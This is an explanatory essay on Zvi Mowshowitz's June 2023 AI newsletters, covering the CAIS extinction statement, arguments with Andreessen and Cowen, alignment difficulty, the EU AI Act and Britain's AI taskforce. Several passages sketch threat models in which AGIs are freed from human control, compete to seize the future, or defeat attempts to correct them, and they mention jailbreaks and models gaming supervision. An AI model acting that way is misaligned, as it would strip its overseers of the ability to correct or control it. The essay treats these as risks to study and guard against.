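# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI posts of June 2023

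## What the weekly posts were and how their author saw AI risk

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes a weekly roundup of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He began the series in February 2023, after writing similar roundups about Covid-19. He also posts it on LessWrong, a discussion site where many readers worry about advanced AI, and commenters there raise some of the best objections to his views.

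The posts are very long, and much of their text is quoted from tweets, papers and news items. Mowshowitz adds comments that range from one word to several paragraphs. The same headings return each week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects everyday uses of language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" covers the failures, including a pharmacist's unsuccessful attempt to get useful work out of ChatGPT. "The Quest for Sane Regulation" is for laws and proposals. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone" appear near the end. The table of contents of *AI #15* has 25 entries. Mowshowitz finished that post while wildfire smoke hung over New York, and told readers that he could not think fully straight. He made his judgements in these posts quickly,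 often within days of the news.

Five instalments came out in June 2023:

| Post | Date | Title | In the news that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI #14 | 1 June | A Very Good Sentence | AI leaders sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| *AI #15* | 8 June | The Principle of Charity | Marc Andreessen and Tyler Cowen argue against alarm about AI |
| AI #16 | 15 June | AI in the UK | Rishi Sunak promotes a British role in AI safety; the European Parliament votes on the AI Act |
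| AI #17 | 22 June | The Litany | Ian Hogarth takes charge of Britain's £100 million AI taskforce |
| AI #18 | 29 June | The Great Debate Debate | Four researchers debate AI risk in Toronto |

The Toronto debate took place on 22 June before a sold-out hall. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

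At the start of June 2023, GPT-4 was eleven weeks old. It was OpenAI's newest foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which many applications run) and the leading frontier model (one at the limit of what AI could then do). Google's Bard lagged behind it. Anthropic's Claude had just become able to take in about 75,000 words at once. Few people had much use for these models yet. The investor Daniel Gross cited a figure of 2% for adults who found ChatGPT "extremely useful". Political attention had grown faster than use. In March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators at a hearing for regulation that included revocable licences for the most capable models.

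### Two phases

Mowshowitz judged most of this news by whether it was relevant to extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans. He did not dismiss lesser harms such as bias, fraud and job loss, which he called mundane, but he thought society could mostly handle them as it usually does, by fixing products after they fail. That method cannot work for extinction because nobody would be left to fix the product.

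In his 15 June post, Mowshowitz described two phases that humanity would have to survive. The first begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People must make such systems follow instructions, or a set of principles, well enough that humans do not immediately lose control. This is what most people mean by the "alignment problem". He thought it was very hard, partly because he expected humanity to get only one serious attempt.

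The second phase is to reach a stable world with those systems in it. Mowshowitz thought this would also be very hard, because people would be competing for money and power, many of them would not be thinking clearly, and some would not care much whether humanity survived. He compared the two phases to the acts of a game in which a player can finish the first act with too few resources left to win the second.

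The "first try" condition came from an older argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In *On AGI Ruin*, Mowshowitz treated one of its claims as central, that once one group can build AGI, others will soon be able to as well. A careful group in the lead therefore cannot wait until the problem looks solved. If the first sufficiently powerful system can also defeat any attempt to correct it, people will have no chance to fix their mistakes and try again.

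### How obedient machines could still end badly

The two-phase sketch condensed a longer argument. On 31 May Mowshowitz had published four essays as entries in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest was about how likely a catastrophe from loss of control over AGI would be if AGI arrived by 2070. He posted all four essays within ten minutes, and reported the next day that people do not like posts being published so close together.

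Mowshowitz's essay *Stages of Survival* explains why success at alignment might not be enough. He sorts possible worlds by how far AGI has progressed and how many parties have access to it, then asks which of these worlds could last.

Mowshowitz expected that even if alignment worked, and many people each had an AGI that obeyed them, some would set theirs free. People had already campaigned to "free" Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, so he did not expect a law or an ordinary penalty to stop everyone. Other owners would loosen their control because a system earns more when it doesn't have to wait for human approval. Shutting down the AGIs that nobody controlled would take cooperation across borders, perhaps against a system that was making money and paying people to act for it. Investigators might not be able to tell whether the person or the AGI was in control.

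If the uncontrolled share keeps growing, AGIs end up competing for control of the future. Humans then survive only if the AGIs have some reason to leave them the resources they need to live. An AGI that cares about humans is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't, and its concern would have to last through many rapid rounds of change and competition.

AI could cause harm even if nobody freed it from human control. In the same 15 June post, Mowshowitz discussed a story by the researcher Andrew Critch, which Critch had retold in a new paper with Stuart Russell. In the story, companies hand more and more of their decisions to AIs that pursue profit. Each company gains at first, but the AIs' actions also harm everyone else in ways that existing law does not cover and that people increasingly fail to foresee. Eventually, the AIs' actions together exhaust something that humans need. Mowshowitz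 said an economist would expect this. The problem comes from the incentives, so it would remain even if every AI obeyed its owner perfectly.

He considered several possible solutions. Humans might keep an economic advantage in some kind of work, AGIs might respect property rights, or governments might tax uncontrolled systems so heavily that they could not grow. He found most of these implausible, or workable only with intrusive government and strong international coordination. A world with one AGI, or a few under tight control, looked more stable to him. But whoever controlled those systems might rule everyone else, and he listed permanent dictatorship among the outcomes that people might reasonably call catastrophic.

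Mowshowitz concluded, "Solving alignment and building AGIs may or may not kill you." His argument supports that but does not yield a probability, and he called the scheme a "fake framework", to be used only where it helps. It also assumes very powerful machines, as pointed out by a reader, who suggested that half a data centre might provide the equivalent of only one Einstein and that self-improvement might only double that. Such a world might look much like the present one, with no steady slide towards machine control. The objection is fair, because the slide depends on AGIs outcompeting people in all areas.

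Mowshowitz had included the question of a plateau near human level in *The Crux List*, his catalogue of questions that people's estimates of the danger depend on. Its many other questions include whether human extinction would be a catastrophe if it were slow, voluntary and pleasant, and how long governments would switch off the internet to stop an escaped AGI. He had expected no short answer to why experts disagree so widely, and the length of the list was part of his case that people start from different intuitions about dozens of linked questions, so settling one seldom settles the argument. People disagreed even about what counts as a "catastrophe", and when a Twitter thread offered 20 concrete futures, respondents were strongly divided on most of them.

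The word "alignment" has a similar problem. It commonly means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, but *Types and Degrees of Alignment* lists ten targets the word might cover. These include doing what the user literally says, what the user meant, what is best for the user, and what society as a whole wants. Mowshowitz argued that these conflict, so a system can have at most one of them as its primary target. One commenter answered that people serve their families, communities and countries at once, and that an AI might likewise improve on several targets without being perfect on any. That answer is reasonable for ordinary cases, but it helps less when the targets conflict and the system is powerful enough for the choice between them to matter.

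He also graded alignment by strength. The weakest grade is "fragile alignment", which he thought was all that developers knew how to achieve in 2023. A chatbot with fragile alignment behaves acceptably in familiar situations but can misbehave in unusual ones, and users can find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around its training. The strongest grade is "robust alignment", which would hold far outside the conditions of training, though he was not sure the idea was even coherent.

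The fourth essay, *To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens*, focused on the questions most likely to change the contest judges' minds. Its title is also advice Mowshowitz gives in the list of cruxes, where he recommends working out what would follow from a scenario instead of starting from a good ending and searching for a route to it.

### How hard is alignment?

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had offered a way to think about how hard the first phase might be without claiming to know. Olah drew a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. The steam engine stands for ordinary engineering by trial and improvement, and the Apollo programme for a vast but achievable project. P versus NP is a question in theoretical computer science that had gone unsolved for half a century. Olah drew three bell curves over the scale, each showing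 how likely a different camp might consider each level of difficulty.

Mowshowitz liked the approach but thought all three curves were much too confident. He also doubted that the right curve was bell-shaped and expected a few separate spikes, because some of the underlying questions leave little middle ground. One is whether people can state human values well enough in English for a machine to act on them. Another is whether language models can supervise other language models through many rounds without learning to game the measure of success, since the whole method fails if they can't.

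The difficulty of alignment affects what researchers should do. Developers in 2023 relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Anthropic had added constitutional AI, in which the model criticises its own answers against written principles. Refining such methods may be enough if alignment is fairly easy, but Mowshowitz feared that this work would do damage if alignment is hard. It makes AI products more useful, which draws in money and speeds development, and it could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought it plausible, though unlikely, that alignment would prove fairly easy. He thought some people should work on surviving in that case, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that most such work did little to help if alignment was hard and drew attention away from that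 possibility.

Others kept using Olah's scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, placed the case where developers need only train away easily detected bad behaviour at the trivial or steam-engine end, and expected them to succeed in that case. He also thought the evidence had not ruled out Apollo-level difficulty, the middle of the scale. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* is a gloomier direct reply, arguing that even an easy problem would probably prove fatal unless governments and developers took extinction risk more seriously. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the cost of the actual Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in current money, which the AI industry could afford.

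### The dispute over evidence

One reader concluded from the list of cruxes that the people who build and test AI systems should be the best judges of the danger, since it depends on so many technical details. A sharper version of this complaint appeared under the 15 June post, in which Mowshowitz quoted an interview with Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, about the company's approach to safety. He praised one part, a discussion of publishing low-confidence findings with warnings attached. He wrote, with a full stop after every word, that none of the rest had anything to do with us not dying.

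A commenter took this as contempt for science. The commenter, citing the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argued that great scientists have either worked closely with data, as Darwin did, or had a theory that made strong predictions, as Einstein did. The commenter thought AI safety had too little of either, and that its writers should find this alarming.

Another reader replied that experiment was "Not irrelevant, just insufficient." Science usually advances through many failed experiments, but that method can't be relied on when one failure would kill everyone. The reader's example was the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. If the explosion had set the atmosphere on fire, the test would have proved the danger by ending humanity. The physicists had to rule this out beforehand by calculation, which they could do because they had a good theory, whereas AI has no comparable theory.

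The objector withdrew most of the comment and admitted reading Mowshowitz uncharitably, but did not accept the premise that the first failure would be final. A common argument for that premise is "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek power and resources to achieve it. The objector thought this argument too weak to establish doom without further assumptions.

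The atomic example doesn't settle that disagreement, since it shows only what follows if a first failure is final. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, developers can learn from survivable mistakes, and experiments on current models are very useful. Mowshowitz instead expected that fixes that worked on the models of 2023 would mostly fail on much smarter ones. He wrote that if he came to believe that near-term control and long-term alignment were continuous, his estimate of doom from failed alignment would fall dramatically, though he would still worry about the second phase.

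## The extinction statement and the arguments over it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and the American congressman Ted Lieu also signed, as did Mowshowitz, though CAIS left him off its published list. He was pleased that news outlets put extinction in their headlines, and that nobody laughed this time when the subject came up at the White House.

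Mowshowitz called it "a very good sentence". His reason, given in *AI #15*, was that people were still using one argument even though the list of names should have ended it. On 2 June, for example, the election analyst Lakshya Jain wrote that people who believed AI would probably cause human extinction had generally never built any. Alyssa Vance replied by pointing to the signatories, who included the leaders of the biggest laboratories and hundreds of academics.

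The list refutes the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction. But Jain was describing people who think extinction is likely, and the signatories agreed only that the risk deserves priority, so someone who put the chance at 1% could have signed.

### What the signatories meant

The economist Garett Jones admired the sentence partly for what it left open. He pointed out that "mitigating" does not imply a large risk, since halving a small risk also mitigates it, and that pandemics and nuclear war cover a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz was happy to leave the size of the risk open because he thought even the lowest plausible estimates justified work on the problem. But he denied that the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war allowed for a milder outcome, because "extinction" was unambiguous.

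One signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had read the sentence much as Jones did. On 1 June he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had meant that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something to take seriously without panicking. The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

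Schneier's admission supports Mowshowitz's reading of the word, but it also means that a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believed. George McGowan had suggested on Twitter that CAIS used the strongest wording that all the important signatories would accept, so that the least worried of them set the limit. But Schneier, at least, signed something stronger than he believed. Nobody knows how many others did, though it is hard to imagine that Hinton or Bengio misread the statement.

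The reaction to the statement also changed Mowshowitz's vocabulary. He had been writing about "existential risk", a broader term that can include permanent disasters with survivors. After discussing the wording with readers, he decided that most people understood "extinction risk" more easily and began to use it in many contexts.

### Were the company heads sincere?

Many critics ignored the statement's wording and asked why people building AI would sign it. The legal scholar Ryan Calo suggested that companies would find it expensive to deal with AI's immediate effects on labour, privacy and the environment, whereas focusing on a far-fetched scenario would require little change to their business. He also suggested that talk of extinction made their products sound immensely powerful. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms influence the rules to keep competitors out.

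Mowshowitz replied mostly with sarcasm. He wrote that the supposed lobbyists were so crafty that they had not even mentioned regulation. He also thought Calo's account was inconsistent, because Calo granted that many signatories held their beliefs in good faith. Mowshowitz said he would love it to be true that, as claimed, protection against extinction would cost the companies little.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gave a better answer by pointing out that more than 250 of the signatories, by his count, were university professors with no products to advertise or business model to protect. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the whole statement as marketing, but it doesn't show that Altman, Hassabis or Amodei were sincere, since their companies could benefit from both the publicity and the rules.

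The obvious test of the company heads' sincerity was whether they would stop developing AI. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz discussed why people at the laboratories continue, using a list of explanations by Daniel Eth, who writes about AI risk. According to Eth, some think their own research is harmless or even helps with safety. Some think somebody will build AGI anyway and that they would do it more carefully. Others think AGI is too far away for their work to matter, or want the scientific discovery for its own sake. A few would even accept human extinction to get AGI. Mowshowitz added money and career advancement to the list.

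Most of these explanations are compatible with a real fear of extinction and with commercial interest, and a chief executive could easily have both. The signatures are therefore weak evidence about motive, but they make it harder for the companies to claim later that nobody warned them.

### What to ask governments for

Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher, wrote that people worried about extinction had done the easy part by getting attention, and that gloating about it annoyed the people whose help they would need. He thought the harder job was to build coalitions with those who disagreed with them. He listed measures that many sceptics of extinction risk already supported, including legal liability, audits and certification of models, funding for safety research, and a duty to report the training of frontier models. He advised the worried to accept three-quarters of what they wanted while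 they could get it. Jess Whittlestone, who also works on AI policy, agreed that people concerned about any kind of harm from AI could campaign together for stronger oversight of the companies.

Mowshowitz supported those measures but doubted that they would achieve three-quarters of what he wanted. If they left humanity almost as likely to die, they might be nearly worthless for his main purpose. He was open to arguments that a measure would reduce the danger a little, or lead to something that would reduce it a lot. He objected to people who called him unrealistic without making either argument. A coalition for one goal could be a very good or a very bad way to pursue another, depending on whether the first led to the second.

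CAIS soon gave him something to apply this test to. It followed the statement with an outline of three proposals:

- Make the developers of general-purpose AI legally liable for harm, so that a disclaimer cannot pass all the responsibility to the businesses that use their models.
- Regulate the development of these models as well as their use, including the choice of training data.
- Require human oversight of automated systems, with the power to override a decision.

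CAIS took the first two from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, a research group that focuses on AI's present effects on society, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act. Shavit had recommended this kind of common ground. Mowshowitz complained that the list was aimed more at mundane harms than at extinction and left out the most valuable steps.

He was largely right about the list. Liability might make companies more careful in general, but no court could award damages after an extinction. A human override is useful only if the system cannot block it. CAIS did argue that closer scrutiny of training data would slow the development of more capable systems, though that would be an indirect method.

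Shavit's own list is better, because it includes a duty to report large training runs. Andrew Critch, the researcher whose story of profit-seeking AIs Mowshowitz discussed that month, put the chance of human extinction at about 80%. His best guess at what might prevent it was worldwide limits on computing power, supported by records and audits. Reporting large training runs would be a step towards those records. Someone worried only about fraud or bias could also support it, so on this measure at least, the coalition and the people worried about extinction wanted the same thing.

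### Two optimists

Tyler Cowen, a George Mason University economist and blogger whom Mowshowitz greatly respected, called the sentence a mistake from every point of view except perhaps that of an accelerationist, someone who wants AI development to go faster. He explained why he expected a political backlash in a Bloomberg column, *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*.

Cowen's most serious argument was that the more people describe AI as powerful enough to end humanity, the more likely national security officials are to take over the issue from ordinary regulators. Those officials doubt that anyone could enforce an international agreement on China or Russia, so they will insist that American technology stay ahead. Warnings meant to encourage caution could therefore speed up research.

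Cowen also thought the statement showed how narrow the movement was. The best-known signatories came from the West Coast, with clusters in Toronto and Britain, and a congressional aide would notice that there were no community bankers or car dealers from the Midwest and South. He also objected that the signatories had offered no policy. If scientists saw an asteroid approaching, he wrote, they would surely have specific recommendations for deflecting it.

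Mowshowitz found these arguments so strange that he did not answer them properly. He asked whether CAIS should have looked for car dealers in Republican districts, and whether Cowen believed that the current path of AI involved no extinction risk. "The questions answer themselves," he wrote. But the answers were not obvious. Cowen had said in the column that he did not think the current path posed such a risk, and his remark about car dealers was reasonable political advice, because members of Congress listen to prominent business owners in their districts, whatever those people know about AI.

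On 6 June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) went much further in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words. He predicted a patient AI tutor for every child, faster scientific progress and an economic boom. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he told an interviewer he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

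Andreessen discussed five dangers and accepted only one, that AI would help bad people do bad things. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called the belief unscientific, and asked what observation would disprove it and how anyone would know the danger was getting close.

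Much of the essay was about the motives of those who disagreed. Andreessen compared these people to two groups that gained from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s: Baptists, who sincerely wanted it, and bootleggers, who got rich by selling illegal drink. In AI, the Baptists were people who truly feared disaster, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would shut out new competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually won. He also counted as a probable bootlegger anyone paid by a university, think tank or campaign group to spread alarm, which would include some of Belfield's professors. He said AI risk had become a cult.

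Mowshowitz thought the arguments were "remarkably and puzzlingly poor" for someone of Andreessen's ability. He relayed a name for the method, "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's term for answering an argument by speculating about why someone holds it. The charge is fair to much of the essay, but the category error objection is a real argument. Andreessen also asked a good question about how to recognise approaching danger, and the people he criticised had no agreed answer to it.

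The writer Alan Jacobs found a contradiction in Andreessen's essay. In marginal notes, he observed that Andreessen first describes AI as infinitely compassionate and later, when discussing danger, as mere code that wants nothing. Jacobs made this criticism even though he saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a point-by-point reply. He disputed the claim that people would control AI like any other technology, arguing that it might become more powerful than any human. He added that good intentions would not be enough, since the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear power plant had not wanted it to melt down. He gave a laboratory leak in Wuhan as a second example, though the origin of Covid-19 is disputed. Patel also thought that much of the harm from China building advanced AI first would come from China neglecting alignment.

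Patel's readers disagreed about how much of this was right. One argued that China's government had every reason to work on alignment, because it wanted AI to follow its political line. Another defended the category-error argument, and compared regulating AI because of an imagined superintelligence to regulating lasers in case someone built one that could cut through the Earth's core. A third answered Andreessen's toaster comparison. Developers train language models to minimise a measure of error, and the models acquire abilities that nobody specifically asked for, such as grammar and problem-solving. A model might acquire a harmful goal in the same way without being alive. This doesn't show that a model will acquire one, but it defeats the argument that only living things can be dangerous in this way.

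### The dial of progress

Mowshowitz wrote detailed responses to Cowen and Andreessen, then deleted them because he had decided that rebuttal missed the point. In mid-June he published a theory of why two such intelligent people would argue so badly.

According to the theory, they believed that public debate could not handle fine distinctions, so support for progress as a whole could only rise or fall. Warnings about AI would therefore reduce support for progress in every field, including housing, energy and medicine. They also expected the warnings to produce bad AI rules that protected established firms and restricted useful products without preventing extinction. Anyone who believed this might conclude that they should cheer for progress as loudly as possible, and that the accuracy of each argument hardly mattered.

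His best evidence was a March 2020 exchange between Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had proposed letting small groups choose to catch Covid-19 under controlled conditions and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because governments could send the public only very blunt messages. Mowshowitz agreed that much, but not all, of the Covid debate had worked this way. People had gradually become more sensible about masks, surfaces and outdoor activities because some of them had insisted on getting the details right.

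He sympathised with the people he was describing. If such a dial existed, he wrote, he would turn it up as far as it would go in practice, even with AI included, because a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI. He also proposed trades between the two sides. People worried about extinction could campaign harder for housing and energy, and direct their warnings about AI more to laboratories and officials than to the general public. In return, the optimists could stop making bad arguments against extinction risk, and perhaps privately support work on it. In August he discussed the theory with the economist Russ Roberts on the EconTalk episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023).

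Mowshowitz had faulted Andreessen for explaining his opponents' motives, then did so himself after deleting his rebuttals, which was arguably a kinder form of Bulverism. However, he assumed that both men meant well, presented his explanation as a guess and asked them to correct it. He had also argued for the danger at length elsewhere, so he was not explaining their motives instead of making his own case. But the theory still took for granted that their arguments were too poor to be sincere, and readers who had not seen the deleted rebuttals had to take his word for that.

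A simpler explanation, at least for Cowen, is that he disagreed. Besides the denial in his column, he told the magazine *The Point* that he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought that Cowen and especially Andreessen were probably showing a common bias by reasoning from a conclusion they already liked. Another pointed out that people do distinguish between kinds of progress, since most want governments to control extremely destructive weapons and do not consider this opposition to technology.

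Mowshowitz wrote that Hanson favoured unlimited progress and expected it to lead to human extinction. Hanson objected that he expected humanity's descendants to change a great deal, and that calling this "extinction" gave the wrong impression. Mowshowitz apologised for not asking him first and rewrote the passage.

The image of the dial suits Andreessen better. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, a later essay in *The New Atlantis* on his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", opens with a dial labelled "Progress" in Andreessen's brain, which he has turned up to the maximum. He was still making a similar case in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation published in June 2026. The two discussed AI's economic promise, and Andreessen blamed regulation, policy choices and limited infrastructure for many of the biggest obstacles. This fits a man who cares about progress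 in general, but it isn't evidence that he ever used an argument he knew to be bad.

### A statement with a demand

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too. The signatories were more varied than in 2023 and included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

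The new statement met two of Cowen's objections, because it contained a specific demand and had support well beyond the technology industry. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it. All three had signed CAIS's one-sentence statement in 2023, which contained no demand that they stop anything.

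## The EU vote, the UK summit and the first moves in Washington

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for its version of the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. As IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* explains, the vote set Parliament's position for negotiations with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, but did not put the Act into force. The negotiations began the same evening.

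The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets requirements for high-risk ones, and leaves most alone. Parliament lengthened the lists of banned and high-risk uses, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bans now covered live biometric identification in public places, predictive policing based on profiling, the scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. The high-risk list grew to include systems for influencing voters, the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, software used to decide who can get health or life insurance, and software used to monitor exams for cheating.

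Parliament also wrote a new article for foundation models, 28b, the text of which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal documents. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained. It would also have to check its data for bias, bring in independent experts to evaluate the model, limit energy use, and enter the model in a public register. These duties would apply even to models given away under an open-source licence. Developers of generative systems such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that content came from AI, guard against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

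Mowshowitz wrote the next day that he had "actual zero idea" what it meant to assess and mitigate risks to the environment and democracy. He would have liked it to mean stopping an AI from boiling the oceans, but was fairly sure that it did not. His complaint is stronger for democracy than for the environment. A separate paragraph of Article 28b covered energy and waste and required developers to build in ways of measuring a model's consumption. The article offered no comparable help with testing a language model for danger to democracy.

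His larger objection was that the European approach did not look likely to stop the bad things while encouraging the good ones. Siméon Campos, an AI safety researcher whom he had quoted in *AI #15*, blamed the word "AI". Because it covers both simple software and large language models, Campos said, 80% of the effort in the Act went to systems less than a tenth as dangerous as the language models. Those figures were guesses, but most of the Act did concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, rather than the general abilities of the most powerful models.

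In the following week's post, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, pointed out that the Act exempted research and development, so it neither limited the largest training runs nor required inspections of them. He thought limits and inspections were the main tools a regulator could use to address the risks of superintelligence. Article 28b required developers to reduce risks throughout development, but they had to show compliance only when they released a model or put it to use, so nobody would have checked a dangerous training run while it was under way.

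Article 28b required developers to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility", a word Mowshowitz should have given more attention. Alignment researchers use it to mean that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. The article did not define the term, so the legislators may have meant something more ordinary.

Mowshowitz was less critical of the Act's ban on emotion recognition. Kevin Fischer, an AI entrepreneur, had cited the ban when he called Europe a dead zone for AI. Mowshowitz replied that language models recognise emotions all the time and that nobody was going to ban them for it. The ban was aimed at employers who monitor whether their staff seem cheerful enough, and he thought this was "not the craziest place to draw a line".

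Mowshowitz also expected the Act's vague drafting to cause trouble. He wrote that there was a reasonable way to apply the requirements and several unreasonable ones, and that one of the unreasonable ones would almost certainly happen. OpenAI had already lobbied against part of the Act, telling EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Mowshowitz did not think it hypocritical for a company to ask for regulation and oppose a particular rule, but he noted that there was no evidence that OpenAI had lobbied to make any of the Act stricter.

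### The Act that Europe adopted

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. When the European Parliament announced it, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had led the work, said the Act would ensure that large, powerful models did not present "systemic risks to the Union", a clearer target than the one in the June text.

The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. All of them must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer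 must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

The threshold resembles what Mowshowitz had recommended in *AI #15*. He argued that developers would build systems to fall outside any definition based on abilities, so regulators should look at the inputs to a model and then exempt systems that were provably narrow. The list of dangers also moved closer to his view. The Commission's 2025 code of practice for these developers names loss of human control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. However, Dalrymple's objection still applies, because the Act continues to exempt research and development before a model reaches the market.

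The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, which take up much of the Act, have been delayed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies need to comply. They published the first one only in October 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has therefore moved the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Because of this delay, Europe is regulating the most powerful models first, the order Campos would have preferred.

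The amendment also banned AI-generated images of child abuse and sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels has given itself more time without reducing those demands. Her criticism is compatible with Mowshowitz's, since a law can burden ordinary software heavily and still do little to prevent extinction.

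### Britain's £100 million

Mowshowitz changed his mind about the British government twice in three weeks. In *AI #15*, on 8 June, he relayed reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, was considering a global AI watchdog in London and would propose an international summit during a visit to America. A government adviser said officials had given Sunak a list of technologies for which Britain might lead in setting international standards. Sunak chose AI over semiconductors and space. Mowshowitz commented that the country needed to show leadership in something, "and AI it is".

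A week later he was more worried. He thought Britain was well placed to act, with DeepMind in London, two great universities and no obligation to follow EU rules. But the plan for a £100 million taskforce began with "foundation model infrastructure", and he concluded that the government would probably spend most of the money on making AI more capable. The only safety work he could find concerned mundane harms. He feared that people would warn of extinction, the government would hold a conference, and the money would then go to capabilities and to Web3, a label for internet services built on blockchains. He thought this outcome was the default but not inevitable.

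The phrase that alarmed Mowshowitz was already seven weeks old. It came from *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK government press release of 24 April 2023, published five weeks before the extinction statement. The government promised to invest in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and to begin trials in public services within six months. Mowshowitz was right that ministers had designed the taskforce mainly to help Britain build and use AI. They also wanted the country to set a standard for safety.

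On 18 June the UK government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 2023). Hogarth was an investor who had written an essay for the *Financial Times* that spring headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. In an appeal for recruits, reproduced in the effective altruism forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, he wrote that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". In April the government had described the same sum as money for infrastructure and procurement.

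On 22 June Mowshowitz called the taskforce "our best shot" at real progress against extinction risk. In a separate post he urged qualified readers to apply, because the taskforce was short of skilled people and had only until the summit to prove itself. He thought they had no better opportunity to help unless they could start a sizeable organisation of their own.

He also believed that there would be no second chance. When a reader asked why, he replied that opponents would cite a failure against every later proposal, and that the officials who had used up their influence on this attempt would be unable to answer them. Another reader agreed that a quick second attempt was unlikely but expected circumstances to change enough to allow later ones. A third warned that the Conservatives would almost certainly lose power within about a year, and that Labour might then turn the taskforce towards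 offensive chatbots and job losses. Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, was more hopeful in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* He saw broad recognition of AI's importance in both main parties, and thought that Britain could act as a bridge between American and European policy.

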